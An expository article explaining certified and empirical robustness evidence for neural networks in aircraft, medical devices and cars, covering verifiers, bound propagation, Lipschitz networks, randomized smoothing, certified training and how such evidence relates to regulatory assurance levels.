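# Certified and Empirical Robustness Evidence for AI in Aircraft, Medical Devices and Road Vehicles

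## What do certified robustness, empirical robustness and assurance level mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, which a training procedure fits to example data. Manufacturers of aircraft, medical devices and road vehicles want to use neural networks for tasks that hand-written rules do badly, mostly interpreting images and other sensor signals. Because these products are regulated, manufacturers must show an authority that they stay safe in poor conditions. For a neural network, part of this is showing robustness, which means that the output stays correct when something disturbs the input. *Certified robustness* is a proof, or a statement with a bounded error probability, that no disturbance in a defined set changes the output on a given input. *Empirical robustness* is how well the network performs under the attacks, corruptions and field conditions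 that someone has tried.

Very small disturbances can change a network's classification. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification from red traffic light to green. They concede that this example is arguably artificial, and also show a physical attack, a road sign on which someone had altered the digit 3.

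Suppose a carmaker needs approval for a camera network that classifies traffic lights. Its engineers could offer the authority any of three kinds of evidence. The first is a certificate that, on 62% of test images, the network answers correctly and no change of up to 2 brightness steps (out of 255) in each pixel alters that answer. The second is a test showing that the strongest attack they ran, under the same limit, failed on 72% of the images. The third is a set of field tests, say 40,000 km of driving through rain, dusk and fog with a record of every misread light. All three results could be true of the same network, and none of them implies the others.

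### Perturbation sets, certificates and attacks

An *input* $x$ is here one image, stored as a list of $n$ numbers. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to it. The *perturbation set* $S(x)$ is the exact collection of altered inputs that a robustness claim covers. In the carmaker's case it contains every image in which each number differs from the original by at most $\epsilon = 2$:

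$$S(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

Mathematicians call this an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. A common alternative, the $\ell_2$ ball, limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so it permits a larger change in a few pixels if the rest barely change. The choice of ball affects which changes a certificate covers. The single green pixel in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's image changes by much more than 2 steps, so the carmaker's certificate would not cover it.

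The network is robust on $x$, with respect to $S$, if

$$\text{for every } x' \in S(x), \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

A *certificate* for $x$ is a proof of that statement. A *verifier* is a program that looks for such a proof and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false claim proved. Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish soundness from *completeness*, which requires that the verifier never return "unknown" and that every "false" be a real violation. Incomplete verifiers can handle larger networks, so "unknown" is a common answer in practice.

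An *attack* is a search for a counterexample, some $x'$ in $S(x)$ with $f(x') \ne f(x)$. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on $x$, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust, because there may be counterexamples among the points the search never visited.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as the largest $\epsilon$ for which the decision stays the same everywhere in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around that input. Computing this radius exactly is intractable, but a certificate gives a lower bound and a counterexample gives an upper bound. If the verifier succeeds at 2 brightness steps and an attack succeeds at 5, the safe radius is at least 2 and less than 5.

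The formal statement does not require $f(x)$ to be correct. A network that classifies an image of a red light as green, and does the same for every image in the set, is robust on that image. *Certified accuracy* therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate.

A verifier can also prove properties other than an unchanged label. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's general form, every input that meets a precondition must produce an output that meets a postcondition. For example, the carmaker could ask for a proof that no image within 2 steps of a given red light is classified as green. This property is weaker than full robustness because it allows a red light to be classified as amber, but it more directly addresses the accident that the authority worries about.

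### How the two measures bracket the truth

In a hypothetical test, the network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 undisturbed images. The verifier certifies 620 of those 900, and the network still classifies 720 of them correctly under the attack. The verifier and the attack use the same perturbation set.

| Outcome for the image | Images | Robust and correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with no disturbance | 100 | No |
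| Correct, but the attack found a counterexample | 180 | No |
| Correct, no counterexample and no certificate | 100 | Undecided |
| Correct, with a certificate | 620 | Yes |

The number the carmaker would like to have is the true robust accuracy, the share of images on which the network answers correctly for every member of the set. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), checking this exactly is computationally intractable in general, so evaluators fall back on attacks, which give an upper bound. A stronger attack causes more misclassifications and pulls the bound down, usually at a higher computing cost. The lower bound comes from the certificates. Every image with a valid certificate is robust, and every robust image survives every attack, so

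$$\underbrace{62\%}_{\text{certified accuracy}} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \underbrace{72\%}_{\text{empirical robust accuracy}}$$

The 100 undecided images make up the gap. The network may be robust on some of them, but the verifier's approximations are too coarse to prove it. Others may have counterexamples that the attack missed. A more precise verifier or a stronger attack would shrink the gap. Until then, the network's robustness is known only to lie between 62%, which counts all 100 as failures, and 72%, which counts them all as robust.

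The ordering also offers a check on the software. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that empirical robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, exceeded certified accuracy at every attack budget. The paper presents this as an indication that the certification is correct, but the evidence is rather weak. In the carmaker's example, the attack could break 50 of the 620 certified images, which would expose a serious bug, and the totals could still be 720 and 620. It is more useful to compare the results image by image, because even one image with both a certificate and a genuine counterexample inside the set means there is an error.

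The bracket holds only if both figures use the same perturbation set and denominator, and published figures do not always do so. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a classifier that detects intrusions in computer-network traffic. It computes empirical robustness over only the correctly classified samples, but certified accuracy over all samples. In the traffic-light example, this would give an empirical figure of 720/900, or 80%, against a certified figure of 62%, nearly doubling the apparent gap. The perturbation sets also differ. The attack works within an $\ell_\infty$ ball and the certificate covers an $\ell_2$ ball of the same numerical radius, although with $n$ features the $\ell_\infty$ ball reaches $\sqrt{n}$ times as far. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and calls its comparison a consistency check. It attributes the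 margin, which is up to 30 percentage points on one dataset, to a conservative statistical bound from only 200 samples. Some of that margin could equally come from the different denominators, or from the attack, which the experimenters built against a substitute model and then transferred.

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer, produces certificates of that statistical kind. Its certification step has a failure probability $\alpha$ that the user sets, so an input can pass without being robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore describes certified accuracy, the share of inputs that pass, as "approximate" and shows how to turn it into a lower bound that holds with high probability. The correction is usually small. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,000 images, the expected number of false certificates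 is at most one, so the carmaker's 62% would barely change.

Requiring the same answer across $S(x)$ also assumes that the right answer is the same across $S(x)$. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that certified accuracy (which it calls "verified robust accuracy") is a lower bound on expected accuracy against an adversary with a limited perturbation budget, provided that inputs of different true classes lie far enough apart. The assumption that the right answer stays the same is easy to accept for a change of 2 brightness steps on a traffic light, but a developer would have to argue for it for a faint lesion on a medical scan, because the lesion's contrast with healthy tissue may be only a few steps.

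### Noise, fog and adversaries

Sensor noise, weather and sabotage can all push the traffic-light network into the same wrong answer, but they call for different evidence.

Sensor noise is not chosen to cause errors, so an engineer can measure its distribution and estimate how often it causes one. A certificate covers the worst point in a set, which is harder to establish, but ordinary noise may still fall outside that set. If each pixel carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step, about one pixel in twenty moves by more than 2 steps. Practically every noisy image then lies outside the carmaker's $\ell_\infty$ ball, and the certificate, read literally, does not apply to it. Repeated tests with realistic noise would be more useful here.

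Fog changes the whole image in a structured way and by much more than 2 steps per pixel. A ball small enough to certify does not contain the foggy image, so evidence of robustness to fog has to come from driving in fog, simulated fog, or a perturbation set that describes fog.

A deliberate adversary looks for the worst change they can make. If one image in a trillion within $S(x)$ fools the network, random noise will almost certainly never produce it, while an optimisation procedure might find it in seconds. Researchers developed worst-case certificates for this threat. However, changing pixels by 2 steps requires access to the image data behind the lens, and someone with that access could perhaps just substitute a false image. Altering a road sign requires only paint or tape, but the image of the altered sign falls outside a small pixel ball.

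Safety engineers can account for noise and fog because they can estimate how often these occur. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on aircraft system safety, includes gusts, icing, lightning and bird strikes among the "external events" that an analysis must consider, and lets applicants use accepted probabilities for some conditions in their calculations. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, and the circular lists separate industry documents for airworthiness security. An attack has no stable rate to use in such a calculation. Its frequency may be zero until someone publishes the method, and high afterwards. If every car in a fleet runs the same weights, one working attack may work on all of them. Security engineers therefore ask what an attacker can reach and what resources an attack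 would take, and they expect to revise the answer as attacks improve. A developer who files attack results as safety evidence, or a noise study as security evidence, is submitting evidence to the wrong kind of assessment.

### What an assurance level measures

An *assurance level* is a grade that sets how rigorous the development and verification evidence for a function must be, based on how severely people could be harmed if the function fails. Losing the flight controls can kill everyone aboard, so they need more rigorous evidence than the in-flight entertainment, whose failure harms nobody. Aviation, medicine and road transport use different names and rules for their levels, but all of them take severity into account.

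The maximum acceptable probability of a failure in an aircraft system depends on how severe its effects would be. The FAA expects a catastrophic failure condition, one that would cause multiple fatalities, to have an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less. Analysts estimate these probabilities largely from the failure rates of physical components. For example, they can measure how often valves fail from corrosion or fatigue by observing a large enough sample.

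Software does not wear out, but a mistake in its design is present in every copy from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering conditions recur. The FAA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an *error*, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Engineers used to find errors by exhaustive testing. The FAA considers this impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it accepts *development assurance* instead, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors, such as reviewing requirements and verifying the design against them. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous that work must be.

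The highest software level certifies a careful development process but not a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the aviation software standard DO-178C, which states that developing software to a level does not assign it a failure rate and that safety assessors cannot use levels as they use hardware failure rates. Even regulators have struggled to describe how levels relate to failure probability. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) once proposed guidance under which the objective "extremely improbable" would, for development errors, become a level of confidence in the development process. Airbus replied that assigning a level is not a safety objective, and Boeing warned that readers might infer a link between failure probability and level. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records these objections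 and the withdrawal of the text as controversial.

Some other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, which ties its integrity levels to numerical ranges for dangerous failures and accepts statistical testing of software as evidence. Its defenders, including Ladkin and Littlewood, grant that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but argue that failure is random for practical purposes because nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. Daniels and Tudor respond with the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

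The statistical view suits a neural network with fixed weights and no memory better than the leap-year example suggests. The network's errors depend on which images it receives on the road, so it has a meaningful error rate for a stable mix of roads and weather. That rate applies only to that mix. A *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data used to train and test it, can invalidate the rate without any change to the software.

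Robustness evidence therefore does not convert into a level. Certified accuracy of 62% is a share of test images, and the remaining 38% is not a failure rate per hour. Calculating a failure rate from certified accuracy would require knowing how often disturbances of each size occur, whether an error persists over successive frames, and what the car does with one wrong classification. The attack figure lacks the same information. Neither figure documents the development process, which is what a software level grades. Robustness evidence could become one verification activity in that process, but someone has to specify how much of it each level requires. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* finds existing software guidance inadequate for learned systems, because a designer cannot trace thousands of weights back to higher-level requirements. It describes the types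 of evidence necessary as "not predetermined".

### How evidence reaches a regulator

A *means of compliance* is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement. It is usually not the only acceptable method. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows an applicant to propose an alternative. The alternative must meet the relevant requirements and ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the product concerned. A developer may therefore propose robustness certificates even where no guidance mentions them, but must show equivalence.

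The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as weather, lighting and location, in which a system is meant to work. It determines which disturbances the evidence has to cover. The FAA tells applicants that they should usually assign a probability of 1 to meeting a discrete condition for which they designed the airplane, such as flight on instruments in poor visibility. By the same logic, a carmaker that includes fog in the ODD could not excuse a weakness in fog by saying that fog is rare.

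A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use must be stated because the same machine-learning component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another, as Neogi (2024) points out in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA. She asks developers to check the component against its specification, check the assumptions about its surroundings, and check that the two together produce the required effect. In the traffic-light example, a certificate could support the first check, and measurements of camera noise and weather would be relevant to the second. The third is whether a car with this network, these cameras and these brakes stops at red lights.

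## How is a robustness certificate produced?

Nobody can test every member of a perturbation set, even for very small images. If the carmaker's camera produced images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, each image would contain 3,072 numbers. A change of up to 2 brightness steps allows up to five values for each number, so the set around one image could have $5^{3072}$ members, or about $10^{2147}$. A certificate must therefore come from a calculation that covers all of them at once.

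Most of these calculations use the simple structure of a neural network. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs. It then usually applies the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. To certify the answer "red", a verifier subtracts the green score from the red score and tries to prove that the difference $y$ satisfies $y > 0$ for every image in the set. It then does the same for red and amber.

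### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* carries limits on the inputs through the network, layer by layer, until they become limits on the output. Take a toy network whose input $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and whose input $x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad y = h_2 - 2h_1$$

and the property to prove is $y > 0$.

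The method that needs the least computation, *interval bound propagation*, tracks only the smallest and largest value that each neuron could take. Here $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does $h_1$, while $h_2$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7. The lower bound on $y$ combines the smallest $h_2$ with the largest $h_1$, which gives $1.3 - 2 \times 0.7 = -0.1$. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that $y$ stays positive.

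No input in the box produces $-0.1$. The neuron $h_2$ falls to 1.3 only if $x_1 = 0.9$, but $h_1$ reaches 0.7 only if $x_1 = 1.1$. Interval bounds miss this conflict because they do not record that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of that dependence. Both weighted sums are positive everywhere in the box, so both ReLUs pass them on unchanged, and

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2 - x_1 \ge 3 \times 0.4 - 1.1 = 0.1.$$

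This is a certificate. The output is positive for every input in the box.

It gets harder when a weighted sum can be either negative or positive, because the ReLU then bends inside the range and no single linear formula describes it. Suppose the box is instead $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 and $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.7. The sum $z = x_1 - x_2$ now runs from −0.7 to 0.3. CROWN, a widely used linear method, encloses the bent function between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, so $h_1 \le 0.3z + 0.21$. Substituting this gives

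$$y \ge (x_1 + x_2) - 2\big(0.3(x_1 - x_2) + 0.21\big) = 0.4x_1 + 1.6x_2 - 0.42,$$

and the smallest value of the right-hand side in the box is −0.1. The true minimum of $y$ is 0.1, at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. The property holds, but the verifier has to return "unknown".

The lower line can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, because all such lines stay below the ReLU. A method called α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Other verifiers carry *zonotopes* through the network. These symmetric, flat-sided shapes, unlike boxes, record how neurons vary together.

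A positive lower bound is a deterministic guarantee for the whole set, provided the software is correct and handles rounding properly. Interval bounds take roughly as much computation as running the network twice, and linear bounds take more. Each neuron that could be on either side of zero makes the bounds looser, and this looseness accumulates from layer to layer. On a deep network with a wide perturbation set, bound propagation alone often returns "unknown" even if the network is robust.

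### Complete verification

A complete verifier resolves an "unknown" result by splitting the ReLUs into cases. In the second toy example, if $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.2$. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $y = 3x_2 - x_1 \ge 0.1$. These cases cover every input, so $y$ is at least 0.1 throughout the box, which proves the property.

The number of cases makes verification difficult. If $k$ neurons could each be on either side of zero, there are up to $2^k$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes formal verification as NP-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid examining most of the combinations.

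Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an early one, Reluplex, in 2017. It belongs to a family of programs called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Reluplex searches for a counterexample as follows:

1. It writes down the limits on the inputs, the weighted sums and the opposite of the desired property, here $y \le 0$. It treats the value before each ReLU and the value after it as separate variables.
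2. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to find values that satisfy all of these, and ignores the ReLUs for now.
3. If some pair of values breaks the rule $h = \max(0, z)$, it changes one of the two and repairs the other constraints.
4. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, it splits that ReLU into its two cases and continues with each.

If Reluplex finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If no case has a solution, it has proved the property. Many ReLUs never need to be split into cases, so Reluplex could handle 300-ReLU networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

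*Mixed-integer programming* hands the same problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u\,a, \quad h \le z - l\,(1 - a),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are known lower and upper limits on $z$. Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The optimiser then minimises $y$, and a positive minimum is a proof. It works much faster if $l$ and $u$ are tight, so verifiers usually compute them by bound propagation first.

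The strongest current verifiers use *branch and bound*, which combines case splitting with bound propagation. A verifier usually tries a quick attack first, since a counterexample would end the search. It then bounds $y$ over the whole set. If the bound is not positive, it splits one undecided neuron, or the range of one input, and bounds $y$ again in each part. It discards any part with a positive bound, which can eliminate an enormous number of combinations at once, and splits the others further. It stops when no parts remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. Splitting the inputs works well if there are only a few, as in a controller that reads five sensors, but image networks usually require splits on neurons.

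α,β-CROWN is the best-known verifier of this type. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce its developers' description. Its β component brings the conditions from earlier splits into the bound calculation. In the toy example, the bound for the case $x_1 \ge x_2$ came from the whole box, which includes points where $x_1 < x_2$. This did no harm there, but on a larger network such points could produce a negative minimum that the split had already ruled out. α,β-CROWN also adds extra linear constraints, called cutting planes, and solves many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor. The 2025 version includes the Clip-and-Verify method, which uses the linear constraints to cut away parts of a region that already have a proof. According to the developers, this shrank the running time by more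 than half when they verified the stability of neural-network controllers.

In practice users set a time limit, and even a complete verifier returns "unknown" when it runs out.

### Which networks verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, using the same networks and cloud computers of equal cost. Each *instance* is one network with one property and one time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

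*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 instances on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year since 2021. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, runs one attack and then two kinds of linear bound propagation, with no branching. It came ninth, ahead of four tools, but it probably benefited from entering every benchmark, which those four did not.

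The table shows how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, performed on seven of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues report from the 2025 competition.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
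| Classify small photos, with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Classify small photos into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classify larger photos (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Classify full-size photos (VGG16 on ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

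The first row uses the networks on which Reluplex was a breakthrough, and three of the 2025 tools solved all 186 instances. At the bottom of the table, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 properties allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and 75 of their 200 cases went unsolved, with each pixel allowed to change by at most one brightness step. Transformers contain multiplications and other nonlinear operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

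The traffic-sign row is discouraging for a carmaker because the verifier produced no certificates on that benchmark. It settled 43 of the 45 properties, all by finding counterexamples, which are still useful evidence.

None of these shares is a certified accuracy. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed images for which an attack succeeded or a simple bound proved robustness. A developer who ran the same verifier on a random sample of images could get a much higher or lower share. Another tool, NNV, claimed 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far more than α,β-CROWN, but 19 of its answers counted as wrong when the organisers allowed a tiny rounding tolerance in checking counterexamples. NNV's developers had added a method with only probabilistic guarantees for large networks, which may explain the difference.

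Time limits matter too. The 2026 benchmarks allow an average of about 100 seconds per CIFAR-100 instance. A developer with one product to certify could spend hours per image, but a search that doubles with every extra split soon uses up the additional time.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Instead of verifying an awkward network, a developer can choose one that is easy to certify. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Kd$. Suppose that a two-class network gives positive scores for red and negative scores for green, and that some image scores 0.6. If $K = 1$, then any change that brings the score down to zero must have a length of at least 0.6. The image therefore has a certified radius of 0.6, or in general

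$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the raw score rather than the class. With more than two classes, the certificate is the smallest radius found by comparing the winning class with each of the other classes. A single run of the network gives both the prediction and the certificate.

Finding a small valid $K$ for an existing network is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid $K$, but usually one much larger than necessary. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of 2, the product is 1,024, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.6 to 0.0006, even if the ten layers together never stretch any distance that much. Designers therefore build the layers from *orthogonal matrices*, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1.

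Orthogonal matrices are hard to train because an ordinary training step makes them slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier designs reconstructed the matrix from other parameters at every step, which is slow. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation. They approximate this rotation with a few terms of a power series and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. Their network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position, which also preserves length. They prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, such shifts (with or without a change of sign) are the only convolutions that preserve distances exactly.

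They used these techniques to train networks of up to 2 billion parameters, hundreds of times larger than the CIFAR-100 networks that are hard for VNN-COMP verifiers to handle. The results below are their best on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, ten classes) and ImageNet (ordinary photographs, 1,000 classes), and all the certificates cover $\ell_2$ balls.

| Dataset and network | Certified radius | Accuracy without disturbance | Certified accuracy |
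|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Same network | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| Same network | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for the larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On this scale, 1 is the full range of one number, from black to white. A radius of 36/255 therefore allows one number in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 numbers to change by about 0.65 steps each. A radius of 108/255 allows every number to change by 1.95 steps, which nearly covers the carmaker's perturbation set. For tiny images, 55.8% is therefore close to the certified accuracy the carmaker wants to report. But the $\ell_2$ radius needed to cover 2 steps per number grows with the number of pixels. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about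 3.0, three times the largest radius in the table. A certificate with radius 1 on such an image covers a uniform change of only about two-thirds of a step.

LipNeXt improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by about 8 percentage points over an earlier Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues also claim a gain of 3 points at radius 36/255. However, their comparison includes a version of BRONet, the network from the 2025 paper on block reflector layers, that reached 40.7% with extra synthetic training images. LipNeXt leads that version by only half a point, although it used no extra images on ImageNet. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 only from 21.1% to 22.4%, and doubled the training time per pass.

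### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far require access to the weights, and most depend on the type of layers. *Randomized smoothing* works with any classifier $f$, including one that the developer can run but whose weights they can't see. It builds a new classifier $g$, which takes a majority vote of $f$'s outputs on many copies of $x$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every number in each copy.

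Suppose $f$ outputs "red" on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, which is more than one half, and an adversary moves $x$ by some vector $\delta$. Nothing else is known about $f$, so the certificate must hold for the least favourable $f$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that this $f$ outputs "red" everywhere on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and something else everywhere on the side towards which the adversary pushes $x$.

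Measured along $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. For a share $p_A$ of it to land on the red side, the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Moving $x$ towards the boundary by the length of $\delta$ shortens this distance, so

$$P(\text{red at } x + \delta) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

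"Red" keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side exceeds one half, which means as long as the expression in the large brackets is positive. The certified $\ell_2$ radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The developer does not know $p_A$ and has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose that $f$ gives the same answer on all $n$ noisy copies. If the true probability were below $\alpha^{1/n}$, such a unanimous result would occur with a probability of less than $\alpha$. The developer can therefore use $p_A = \alpha^{1/n}$ and accept an error probability of $\alpha$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $n = 100{,}000$:

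| Error probability $\alpha$ | Lower bound on $p_A$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ | Radius $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.99979 | 3.53 | 0.88 |

Lowering the allowed error probability by a factor of a million, to one in a billion, reduces the certified radius by only about 7%. This probability is the chance that unlucky sampling produced a false certificate for one image. It is not the probability of a catastrophic failure, for which the FAA sets a similar numerical target.

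A larger radius is harder to obtain. At an error probability of 0.001, 1,000 runs give a radius of 0.62 and 10 million runs give 1.21, even if all the copies agree. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.57. Raising $\sigma$ also increases the radius, but only if $f$ still recognises the noisier images.

Every certified decision in the table requires 100,000 runs of the network. At one millisecond per run, this takes 100 seconds, so certifying 1,000 test images would take about 28 hours. A developer can do this once before approval, but a car cannot spend 100 seconds classifying a traffic light. The certificate also applies to $g$, not $f$, so the product must classify many noisy copies of each image. If it needs only the majority answer and no radius, it can use far fewer copies, but it will sometimes abstain or misidentify the majority answer.

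Smoothing can use very large and accurate classifiers. The 2019 paper on randomized smoothing reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classification. Lipschitz networks still have lower certified accuracy on ImageNet. LipNeXt reaches 41.2%, even at a radius less than a third as large. The advantages of Lipschitz networks are that their guarantee is deterministic and requires only one run of the network.

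### Certified training

Networks trained in the ordinary way often have little robustness for a verifier to certify. *Certified training* therefore uses the bounds during training as well as afterwards. For each training image, the training program propagates the whole perturbation set through the current network, usually as intervals. It takes the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other class's score, computes the training error from these worst-case scores, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

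In the first toy example, interval bounds gave $y \ge -0.1$, which was too loose to prove robustness. If training changed the weight on $h_1$ from −2 to −1.8, the same calculation would give a lower bound of $1.3 - 1.8 \times 0.7 = 0.04$, which is positive and so proves robustness. The change makes the network more robust and makes interval bounds, which take little computation, precise enough to prove it. This is why training with loose intervals can work well even though the same intervals prove little about an ordinary network.

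Other kinds of certificate also need suitable training. The classifier used in randomized smoothing has to learn from noisy images, or it will fail on the noisy copies of the input. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt for a radius 1.5 times as large as the one they test.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on undisturbed images. In the ImageNet results above, the 2-billion-parameter network classifies 57.0% of images correctly if trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41.0% if trained for a radius of 1. An authority might reasonably reject that tradeoff for a product that processes ordinary images every second and is rarely or never deliberately attacked. Choosing the radius is therefore a safety decision, and it should come before training because changing the radius later means training a new network.

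More capacity can also reduce certified accuracy if there is too little data. When Hu and colleagues quadrupled the size of their CIFAR-10 network without adding images, certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, so a developer who monitored only that measure would have missed the problem. Adding generated images reversed the fall in certified accuracy.

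### How much the result depends on the training seed

Training is partly random because the initial weights and the order of the images usually depend on a random number called the *seed*. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained twenty copies of a small four-layer image network. Ten were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on photographs of the surface of Mars, to detect frost. Within each group only the seed differed. They stopped training once accuracy on the test set reached 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with several $\ell_\infty$ limits and five minutes per image.

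At a limit of $\epsilon = 0.007$, the digit networks received certificates for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. Their ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The certified share varied less for the frost networks, with standard deviations between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the limit.

The contrast with accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design. Training stopped at a fixed accuracy, so accuracy had little room to vary. The limit of 0.007 also lies where certified robustness changes fastest. The average share of certified digits fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A seed that changed a network's typical certified radius by one-seventh would, by that change alone, move the share by about one standard deviation. Two networks with fairly similar radii can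 therefore have very different certified shares at a single limit, so a curve over many limits would give an authority a fairer picture.

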